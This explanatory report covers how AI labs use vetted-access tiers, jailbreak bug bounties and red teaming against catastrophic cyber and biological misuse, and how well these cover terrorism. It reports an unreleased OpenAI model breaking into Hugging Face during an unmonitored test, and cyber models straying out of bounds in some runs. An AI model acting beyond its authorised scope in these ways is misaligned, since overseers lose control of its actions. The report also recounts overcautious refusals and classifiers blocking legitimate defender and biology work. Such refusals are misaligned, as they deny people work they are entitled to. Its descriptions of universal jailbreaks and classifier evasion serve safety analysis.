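# Limited-access programmes, bug bounties and continuous red teaming against catastrophic misuse of AI, and how far they cover terrorism

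## The misuse problem and the three tools

Frontier AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, use three tools to keep those models from helping people who want to cause mass harm. In a limited-access programme, a laboratory gives vetted people or organisations a model, or a less restricted version of one, that the public cannot use. In a safety bug bounty, it offers money to outsiders who can show a way past the model's protections. In continuous red teaming, testers working for the laboratory attack the system during development and after release. Laboratories built these tools mainly to guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and large cyberattacks. Terrorists could use these methods, but most terrorism involves others, so it is unclear how much of it the tools cover.

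### One request, two senders

Suppose a user gives a chatbot the source code of a widely used program and asks it to find a flaw that would let an outsider take over a machine running the program, and to write a demonstration that the flaw is real. The program's maintainer has good reason to ask for this, because without a demonstration she cannot be sure that the flaw matters or that her repair fixes it. Someone who plans to break into hospitals that run the program would word the request the same way.

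A model that receives only the text cannot separate the two, and a little probability shows why. Write $x$ for the text of the request. The odds that an attacker sent it are

$$\frac{P(\text{attacker}\mid x)}{P(\text{defender}\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid\text{attacker})}{P(x\mid\text{defender})}\times\frac{P(\text{attacker})}{P(\text{defender})}$$

If attackers and defenders are equally likely to write $x$, the first factor on the right is 1 and the text carries no information about the sender. All that remains is the ratio of attackers to defenders among users in general. A more intelligent model does no better, since the missing information isn't in the text. Asking the user to state a purpose helps only a little, because an attacker can copy the maintainer's explanation. (Real attackers are often careless, and then the wording does give something away. The careful ones are the problem.)

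Requests like this are dual-use, meaning that they can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Instructions for opening a lock without its key, for example, help both a locked-out tenant and a burglar. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) makes the same point about whole models, whose growing skill can strengthen defences but also enable attacks at new speed and scale. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used that model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. The model also helped to develop working exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, for 948 vulnerabilities in the kernel of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Linux maintainers could use these findings to repair the kernel,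 but intruders could use them to attack it. The figures are OpenAI's own.

Refusing everyone also blocks legitimate work. When OpenAI tightened the protections on Astra, an earlier model in the same line, the company's vice president Amelia Glaese said they might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*.

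### Catastrophe, uplift and jailbreaks

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale. Laboratories set the threshold differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no numerical threshold. It uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples.

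Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the best other means, such as a web search. As a harmless example, 50 novices might try to bake a sourdough loaf with the help of a search engine, and another 50 with the help of a chatbot. If 20 people in the search group and 35 in the chatbot group bake an edible loaf, the chatbot's uplift is 30 percentage points. If 20 succeed in each group, the uplift is zero, even if the chatbot's advice was fluent.

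The result depends heavily on what the comparison group may use. OpenAI defines its biological and chemical threshold relative to the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) uses those of 2023. Fixing the baseline in the past is useful because help that a rival's chatbot already provides still counts as uplift, so a laboratory cannot discount its own contribution by pointing to its competitors.

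Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harm. They include training the model to refuse, monitoring accounts, banning users, and running classifiers, which are separate models that read prompts or answers and block or reroute those they classify as dangerous. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model give help its safeguards should withhold. For example, if a homework tutor is set up to give only hints, a wording that makes it fully solve one equation is a jailbreak, and a wording that gets full answers to every exercise in the book and the history essay too is a universal jailbreak.

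Universality matters because Anthropic assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon, so a jailbreak that works on one question and fails on the next is of limited use to him. Universal jailbreaks are also much harder to find. In a public challenge on an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers, 339 participants got past the safeguards on the first of eight test questions, and four did so on all eight. The classifiers Anthropic later deployed were smaller and had a lower target for false alarms, so the ratio may not hold for them. The assumption about time also does not hold for every threat. Anthropic acknowledges that a user might extract a good plan in a short session and carry it out without further help, and that its protection is weaker wherever a small amount of guidance is enough.

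### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a laboratory's published policy that ties a model's measured capabilities to required safeguards. The laboratory runs tests meant to bring out everything the model can do in a dangerous area, and compares the results with a threshold it wrote down beforehand. If the model has crossed the threshold, the laboratory must have the required safeguards in place before it releases the model or continues training it.

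OpenAI has two thresholds in each area it tracks, called High and Critical. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High when it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical when it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without a human, given the right equipment. A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development. For Critical models, the 2025 text calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

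Astra was the first model to meet OpenAI's upper threshold, Critical. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that, after several days of internal evaluations, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. By 1 September, after more tests, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold because, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws across many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then made the model less likely to comply with harmful cyber requests and planned a release to a limited group, Business Standard reported. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rates as Critical, to a small set of vetted customers.

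Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, has a similar lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons: models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. A higher threshold covers models that could replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon. For the lower threshold, Anthropic plans to use all three tools: exemptions from its classifiers for trusted users, bug bounties and red teaming, alongside the classifiers themselves and threat intelligence. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Its misuse levels cover CBRN, cyberattacks and, since the third version of September 2025, harmful manipulation.

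These requirements are companies' own rules, and the companies rewrite them. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023. The early ones committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That is a serious argument, and the three tools are among the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless. But Anthropic now expects to meet, and does not guarantee, the stronger standard of a convincing case that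 small teams do not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

OpenAI also said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds imagined there, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Legislation provides some stability from outside the companies. GovAI notes that such frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

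The scheme can also fail at the measuring stage, since an undetected capability triggers nothing. One of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model, which its chief scientist attributed to underestimating what the model could do. No person was misusing the model in that case, but a similar underestimate would also keep a misuse threshold from being triggered.

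### What the tools pass to one another

Crossing a threshold obliges a laboratory to add safeguards, but a maintainer and an attacker can still send it identical requests. Limited access deals with this by using information about the user that isn't in the request. Vetting changes the last factor in the equation above, because attackers should be much rarer among people whose employer, purpose and security practices have been checked than among the public. Anthropic vets users by hand before letting them work without its real-time classifiers. Vetted users and the public can still share the same underlying model. According to Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026), Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are one base model in two configurations. Fable goes to the public with classifiers that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology, and Mythos runs without some of them.

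Bug bounties and red teaming test whether safeguards hold against people without special access, rather than deciding who gets a capability. A bounty pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find, which brings in ideas the laboratory could not have predicted. Red teamers search for weaknesses on the laboratory's behalf. They can start before there is a public product and can examine weaknesses that no bounty covers.

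The value of a finding depends on what the developer does with it. When a bounty hunter reports a universal jailbreak, Anthropic estimates that its engineers can often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days, but that a flaw in the basic design may take weeks or months to fix. Anthropic also uses the bounty systems to test its surveillance. It knows that people are trying to break into these systems, so it runs its slower monitoring classifiers on them to see how many of those people the monitors catch. It uses red-team findings to make the same kinds of repairs. Anthropic (2026) still hosts its October 2024 plan, under which data from bounties, red teaming, monitoring and incident response would go into regular updates of the classifiers.

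Bounties also give internal testers a benchmark. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of developing an in-house method that would find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. It recorded the goal as complete on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with several months of bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026).

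Limited access lets a laboratory send users such as vaccine researchers to a vetted channel, so it can put a stricter classifier on the public one without blocking their work. The stricter classifier is harder for bounty hunters and red teamers to break. If they keep breaking it anyway, the laboratory has a reason to remove the capability from the public channel altogether. But every exemption also creates a credential worth stealing, and Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for markets in access keys leaked from exempted organisations.

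### Actor and means

Bounty hunters look for the flaws that earn rewards, and red teamers test what they are instructed to test. If a laboratory pays for jailbreaks about biological weapons, it learns about biological weapons. Terrorism fits badly into this approach because terrorism and violent extremism (TVE) is a category of actor, defined by motive rather than weapon, while CBRN weapons and cyberattacks are means. The categories overlap only partly, since a state can build a biological weapon with no terrorist involved and a terrorist can drive a hired van into a crowd.

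OpenAI's framework lists more frequent "terror events by non-state actors" as the risk attached to its High biological and chemical threshold, but the threshold itself concerns whether a model gives a novice real help in making a known agent. The result is the same whether the novice is a jihadist, an extortionist or a bored student. That is a strength for keeping the weapon out of reach, since the safeguard does not depend on guessing anyone's motive.

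A good result on the weapon test is no evidence about propaganda, recruitment, fundraising or the planning of an attack with a gun or a vehicle. OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability would tend to exclude gun and vehicle attacks, because they require harm on the scale of thousands of casualties, or the economic equivalent, that is not already possible with existing tools. Both companies have other safeguards for lesser harms; Anthropic, for example, leaves them to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. But the thresholds do not cover those safeguards or require the companies to show that they work. The emphasis on universal jailbreaks has the same limit, since a person planning a simple attack may need only two or three answers.

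## Vetted access to cyber capabilities

Limited access is the only one of the three tools that involves vetting the user, so it comes closest to checking the actor as well as the means. Laboratories have developed it furthest in cybersecurity. Anthropic and OpenAI each started a programme for trusted security workers in the first half of 2026, and by November each had several tiers with separate entry rules. Both companies have rewritten those rules repeatedly, and the details here are as of late 2026.

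### Anthropic: Glasswing, Mythos and Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release widely. It first gave the model to organisations whose software many others depend on, under the name Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which mattered because the model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes).

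In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries the first group had mostly missed, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also says that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools, which is far more than the 200 Anthropic has hand-picked.

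Anthropic released Fable, the configuration with its cyber skills blocked, as one way to reach more people. Fable and Mythos still share one underlying model in version 5.2, the current version in November 2026, so a customer who passes the vetting for Mythos gets the same model with fewer blocks. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

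On a cybersecurity benchmark that Anthropic runs, Opus 5.5, a model on general sale, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.1, which only vetted customers could use, scored 61.7%. On that test at least, Opus's classifiers were blocking more capability than the restricted model had.

A second way to widen access was to give people the model's results without letting them prompt it directly. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access, because a malicious user can then try to steer the model. Since August 2026, its Claude Security product has run Mythos 5 over a customer's own code and returned a list of flaws with suggested patches. A person must approve each patch before it is applied. Customers cannot type in a request for an attack program. This avoids the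 need to tell maintainers from attackers when both word their requests identically, but it limits everyone to the tasks the product was built for.

Security workers who need the model itself apply to the Cyber Verification Program. According to AppSec Santa (2026), it opened in mid-April 2026. It first offered one level of reduced safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. In October Anthropic divided it into three tiers and added Mythos, and Glasswing members began moving into the highest tier.

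### OpenAI: from Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. When it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, a variant that refused less often, it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. About 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview at the time. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," said Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI. That is a fair complaint against a closed list, though OpenAI also limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers at first.

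OpenAI released a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber in May. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses differed by level of access, using a flaw that its discoverers had already published. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working demonstration. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote one for a test environment but declined to try it on a live website, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also prepared the live test. OpenAI had trained the preview mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat the ordinary model on every cyber task. OpenAI released the full version in June with *Daybreak* (2026), which also expanded the wider security programme of that name.

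In August OpenAI split access into Daybreak Blue, for most defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for authorised attacks and exploit research. Normally, separate systems screen requests before the model completes an answer, and the model itself is trained to decline some requests. Blue removes the screening, while Red supplies a model that OpenAI has trained to decline less often.

For the most sensitive requests, only the second change makes much difference. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how OpenAI's models handled advanced requests, such as getting round a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them with all its safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% under Red. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%. An attacker would therefore get far less from a Blue account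 than from a Red one. Blue may still be useful for reviewing code or analysing malware, since OpenAI wrote the test and filled it with hard cases.

Defenders have found the gap frustrating. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many met high refusal rates across the leading models. The newest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, still has its standard safeguards under Blue, though OpenAI says it is working on a change. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their protections.

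GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, is a version of Astra that OpenAI trained for authorised vulnerability research. OpenAI approves organisations for it separately from Red, and by default accepts API requests (those sent by a customer's own programs) only from approved network addresses. It also added monitoring for cyber tasks, checks on whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do, and limits on requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

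OpenAI's own figures suggest that GPT-6 Cyber stays within its instructions better than GPT-5.6-Cyber. Tested without the released product's safety instructions, it went out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs, against 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. No outsider has confirmed these figures. The model's training also included a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, and practice on such cases may account for part of the improvement. More importantly for misuse, the figures cover only runs in which the model strays beyond its task. If a customer lies about owning the target, the task itself is harmful, and a model that stays in scope will carry it out.

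### From application to revocation

Suppose an eight-person firm does penetration testing for hospitals, which pay it to break into their networks and report how it did so. The firm wants a model that will help write exploits, so it applies for Red Team Access, Anthropic's middle tier.

An owner or administrator of the firm's Claude account submits one application for everybody. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the evidence. A well-known firm can show one credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or recent credit for a flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A small one without such a credential needs four things:

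- business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months

Someone inventing a firm to gain access would therefore have to start a year ahead and would still need the certified testers. The lowest tier, Defense Access, requires much less: an individual must show a government identity document, describe the work and, in some cases, take a live selfie.

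OpenAI's application also asks about identity and professional use. According to Biometric Update, OpenAI verifies individuals through the company Persona, and the process covers a government document, bank-style know-your-customer checks, and signals such as the health of the device. OpenAI's terms for organisations make false or outdated answers a material breach of contract.

How the companies decide is much less clear. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed the main considerations: the nature of the work, whether Anthropic can confirm who the applicant is, the legal environment, the tier requested and the final customer. Anthropic is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capability on. For the highest tier, Specialized Access, it reviews each organisation with the US government.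 The document gives no weights for these factors and no acceptance rate.

OpenAI's support staff cannot override a rejection or give details of the checks behind it. In an unconfirmed forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, one applicant described passing the Persona check and still getting a message that OpenAI could not verify the account or that it was ineligible. Keeping the criteria secret makes them harder for an impostor to game, but it leaves honest applicants guessing what to correct. At least once, OpenAI has removed access from some individual Blue accounts because of a technical error in verification and asked their owners to apply again. It did not explain what, if anything, the error had let through.

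Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has made Red Team decisions take longer. A firm waiting for Red Team Access can use the lower tier if it qualifies. Approval can also come faster. AppSec Santa's author was blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon. This speed helps a researcher in the middle of a job, and it also shows that a check at the lowest level of scrutiny may take less than a day.

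Once admitted, the firm can use Claude for authorised break-ins and exploit development, with up to 75 people on the account. Claude's safeguards in other fields, including biology, stay in place. Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference in every tier. Ransomware development also stays blocked for all customers, according to an Anthropic email that Fintable (2026) reproduced. In the same email, Anthropic invites customers to report blocks on work their approval covers, so the classifiers evidently still stop some approved work.

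The firm's approval covers work only on its own systems. To test a hospital's systems, it must apply again, usually to run a "managed service", in which its own staff operate the model and the hospital receives only a finished report. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* allows tests on other people's systems with explicit permission but forbids passing access on to customers. In both programmes, the permission is usually a document between the firm and the hospital, and the model cannot independently verify that it exists.

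Logging is meant to catch what the entry check misses. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from Mythos models for 30 days by default, and the programme requires that people be able to review what the automated monitors flag. Eligible organisations that already have an agreement under which Anthropic retains none of their data can keep it for Mythos 5.2 until Anthropic offers monitoring that works on records stored by the customer. OpenAI handles retention separately from Daybreak, but a GPT-6 Cyber customer whose data it does not retain must set up what it calls Private Safety Processing. Neither company's programme pages give the share of flagged conversations that a person reads or the number of vetted users the monitors have caught.

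Users can lose access under a fixed rule or because the provider judges that they have misused it. If the hospital testers exceed their 75 places, Anthropic suspends access in every workspace until they are back within the limit. An individual in Daybreak can lose approval by unregistering their last qualifying hardware key, a small physical device that proves who is logging in, so that a stolen password is not enough. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees violations, and OpenAI can suspend a customer without a refund. OpenAI's terms also make the customer pay for third-party claims that arise from violations, with no cap on the sum. That should deter a company with assets, but would hardly deter someone who plans a crime and expects to disappear. Users who lose access also keep any exploits the model has already written for them.

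OpenAI says on its current form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". For terrorism, the weak point is motive, because the documents and credentials show who an applicant is and what work he does, but not what he intends. OpenAI's terms forbid assistance to sanctioned entities, a category that includes many designated terrorist groups, but a person with a clean record, a real job in security and violent intentions is not on any list.

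The table leaves out Google because International Business Times names it as a competitor for the same security customers but does not describe a vetted tier of its own. Google was also a Glasswing launch partner, and its cloud service carries all three of Anthropic's tiers.

| Access | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | What the company monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals on paid plans, after an identity or business check | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether flaws are real | Prompts and answers, kept 30 days by default for Mythos; people can review automated flags |
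| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations with evidence of offensive security work; up to 75 users | Authorised break-ins and exploit development | As for Defense; stricter rules on devices, networks and staff background checks |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations with authority to test systems such as power grids; up to 25 users | The highest-severity techniques | As for Red Team, with managed devices |
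| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Vetted individuals and organisations | General models without the cyber screening; Astra keeps its standard safeguards | Misuse monitoring; data retention depends on the customer's settings |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Separately approved customers who do advanced testing | GPT-5.6-Cyber | As for Blue |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a further approval | A version of Astra trained for vulnerability research | Added cyber monitoring, authorisation checks and approved network addresses |

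### The head-start argument

If defenders get a powerful flaw-finding model several months before attackers have an equal one, they can use that time to find and repair the software flaws it exposes. The flaws that are easiest to find should be gone by the time attackers catch up. Anthropic gave this as the purpose of Glasswing, and OpenAI speaks of a "narrowing window" for defenders to prepare.

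In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards. Part of that has already happened. OpenAI released Astra in September, five months after Glasswing began, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Astra was released with protections, however, and the period that matters ends when attackers get such a model without them.

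So far the companies have mainly reported discoveries. Within about two months, Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. OpenAI has also reported what it found in Firefox and Linux with GPT-6 Cyber. TechCrunch reported that the Linux search covered 948 potential issues and that the bug hunt cost $1.2 million. If all the money went on Linux, that is about $1,300 per issue, which many criminals could afford once they had a comparable model. That makes it more urgent for defenders to use their head start.

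Finding a flaw protects nobody by itself. A rough way to see this is to write the share of openings that a head start closes as

$$\text{share closed} = f \times r \times u$$

where $f$ is the share of the flaws attackers would later find that defenders find first, $r$ is the share of those that developers repair, and $u$ is the share of affected machines whose owners install the repair in time. Take some invented numbers. If defenders find 80% of the flaws, developers repair half of them and 60% of machines get the update, the head start closes $0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24$, or 24% of the openings. Even perfect discovery would raise that only to 30%. (The formula treats every flaw and every machine as equally important, which they are not.)

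The count of 10,000 bears only on $f$, and only partly, because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find. Axios reported in April that some security experts doubt that the flaws AI tools find are all new or easy to exploit. Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved to verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, but it did not report in its June announcement what share had been patched. It has since put $35 million in model credits into an open-source security fund whose aims include patching live vulnerabilities.

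Individual cases show that the whole process, from finding a flaw to fixing it, can work. GPT-5.6-Cyber found two flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, OpenAI's researchers checked them and told Google, and Google issued a fix. The evidence at scale is less clear, partly because accounts differ on what has been patched. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, says that the owners of the software had received and patched all of GPT-6 Cyber's finds. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports only that Mozilla had begun to release fixes and that OpenAI had sent Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. A maintainer still has to accept a proposed patch, and millions of machines then have to install it. Some of those machines may be at greater risk in the meantime, because attackers can use a published fix to locate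 the flaw.

Better evidence would start with the share of confirmed flaws that developers have fixed, how long each fix took, and the share of machines running it after 30 or 90 days. Those figures should separate large companies from volunteer projects, whose maintainers are most likely to receive more reports than they can handle. The figures would still leave $f$ unknown. To estimate it, someone could wait until another developer has a comparable model, run that model on the partners' current software, and count the serious flaws it finds that Glasswing missed or left open.

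## Vetted access to biology capabilities

Giving defenders a head start is a weaker reason for vetted access in biology than in cybersecurity. Once the owner of a machine installs the fix for a software flaw, attackers can no longer use that flaw against it. But nobody can withdraw a method for making a pathogen more harmful after other people have learnt it, and protecting the public against the pathogen takes far longer than sending out an update. OpenAI is also stricter about whom it admits in biology. It lets individuals into its Daybreak programme for security work, but gives its biology models only to institutions and academic laboratories.

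### What a head start buys in biology

A new drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years on average from the discovery of its target to approval in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). The 6-to-12-month head start that Anthropic expected for Mythos in June would cover 3% to 10% of that time.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) has a "100 Days Mission" to shorten the time between identifying a threat and having a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Rosalind Biodefense to Expand AI Use in Pandemic Preparedness*. The 100 days begin only when someone identifies the threat, and even if CEPI succeeds, manufacturers must then make the doses and health services must give them.

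Looking for weaknesses in advance is also less useful in biology than in software. Glasswing's partners could use their list of 10,000 software flaws to make repairs. Defenders could not develop a vaccine against each of 10,000 dangerous biological designs, so a list of those designs would probably help an attacker more.

The contrast with software has exceptions on both sides. Many machines never get their updates, and some biological defences work against many threats at once. Better outbreak detection, for example, helps against whichever pathogen comes next. The head-start argument still partly holds for such defences. For most other biology, the case for access rests on medicine, where finding a treatment a year earlier is valuable whether or not attackers ever catch up.

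If dangerous knowledge gets out, the remaining barriers are physical. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI and Anthropic have urged the US government to require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and check their customers. Congress had not passed such a law as of that report.

### OpenAI's institutional programmes

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as having High capability in biology, and activated stronger safeguards for it. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers, and offers selected institutions a less restricted version of its services.

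Only institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI can get access, and they request the application form from their account representative. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls, other signs of good governance, and what they want to use the models for. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects. OpenAI continues to monitor these institutions, and its models still block answers associated with turning biology into a weapon.

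On 16 April 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a separate family of models for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI tested the first model on unpublished RNA sequences with Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to design gene therapies. The model's best submission out of ten ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what a sequence does, and around the 84th at generating new sequences. Counting only the best of ten tries may overstate the model's ability. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna.

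At launch, only US companies on OpenAI's enterprise plan could apply. OpenAI required them to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, maintain controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. It opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September.

OpenAI now offers two tiers of access, described in *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. It runs on the older Rosalind 5.5 model. Research is for "frontier biological work" and includes GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which a limited set of organisations can use. An organisation with Discovery access must pass another review to get Research access.

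OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, although Research customers have the stronger model. Perhaps it relies on the additional review to compensate for the lighter monitoring. That would be reasonable if the main danger were an organisation that lied about itself, but review gives less protection against a single malicious employee at an honest organisation.

To apply, someone with authority to represent the organisation verifies it and describes the research and its intended use. If OpenAI approves, a verified owner or administrator must separately accept the terms and authorise activation. On enterprise plans, OpenAI advises administrators to switch GPT-Rosalind on only for approved members. Approved staff may use it only for internal work, so a biotechnology firm cannot build a public chatbot on it.

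In late May 2026 OpenAI added Rosalind Biodefense, which fits the head-start argument most closely. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company pays for vetted developers to use GPT-Rosalind on projects such as early detection, epidemic modelling and screening. It also extended access to selected US government and allied partners with public health or biodefence missions. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying how AI could help it design and evaluate medical countermeasures, while the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to use GPT-Rosalind to screen modified enzymes faster. CEPI also has access.

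OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* requires applicants to answer questions about biosecurity and access controls. It also encourages them to share findings early and gives priority to projects with a clear plan for distributing their results. Sharing widely makes sense for an outbreak-detection tool, which protects more people as more people use it. For work on the pathogens themselves, it conflicts with the reason for restricting the model, because people who failed the vetting can read the published results.

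### How Fable reroutes biology requests

Anthropic handles the public differently. Classifiers on its public model, Fable, check whether a user is asking for a restricted biology task or the model is producing something harmful. When a classifier detects either, the system sends the request to a weaker model, which was Opus 5 in August 2026. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The user still gets a reply, but from a model that Anthropic considers less able to help someone make a weapon.

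When Fable 5 came out in June, its classifiers blocked almost all biology requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says this was deliberate. The company's tests had shown that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant uplift. The classifiers were not yet precise enough to isolate dangerous requests, so Anthropic also blocked requests that were very probably harmless, as a safety margin.

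Even a precise classifier would have trouble with some requests, because legitimate research can involve dangerous material. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on the parts of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Anthropic also worries that sophisticated attackers, including states, know about this overlap and disguise their work as ordinary research. It cites a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

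On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the range of biology requests that its classifier blocks. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the set of rules for what to block, to describe harmless uses in detail. After consulting experts inside and outside the company, it produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

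That figure means that for every 1,000 test requests that caused a fallback before the update, about 150 did so afterwards. Anthropic says the other 850 or so should be safe to answer. If so, at least 85% of the original fallbacks were unnecessary. However, some of the 850 could be dangerous requests that the new classifier misses. The word "generally" allows for such misses, and Anthropic did not say how many there might be.

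The change mostly benefited patients, students and clinicians, who can ask Fable about lab results, symptoms or textbook biology with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) repeated the 85% figure in September, when Fable 5.1 came out, but the figure probably refers to the August improvement, not a second one.

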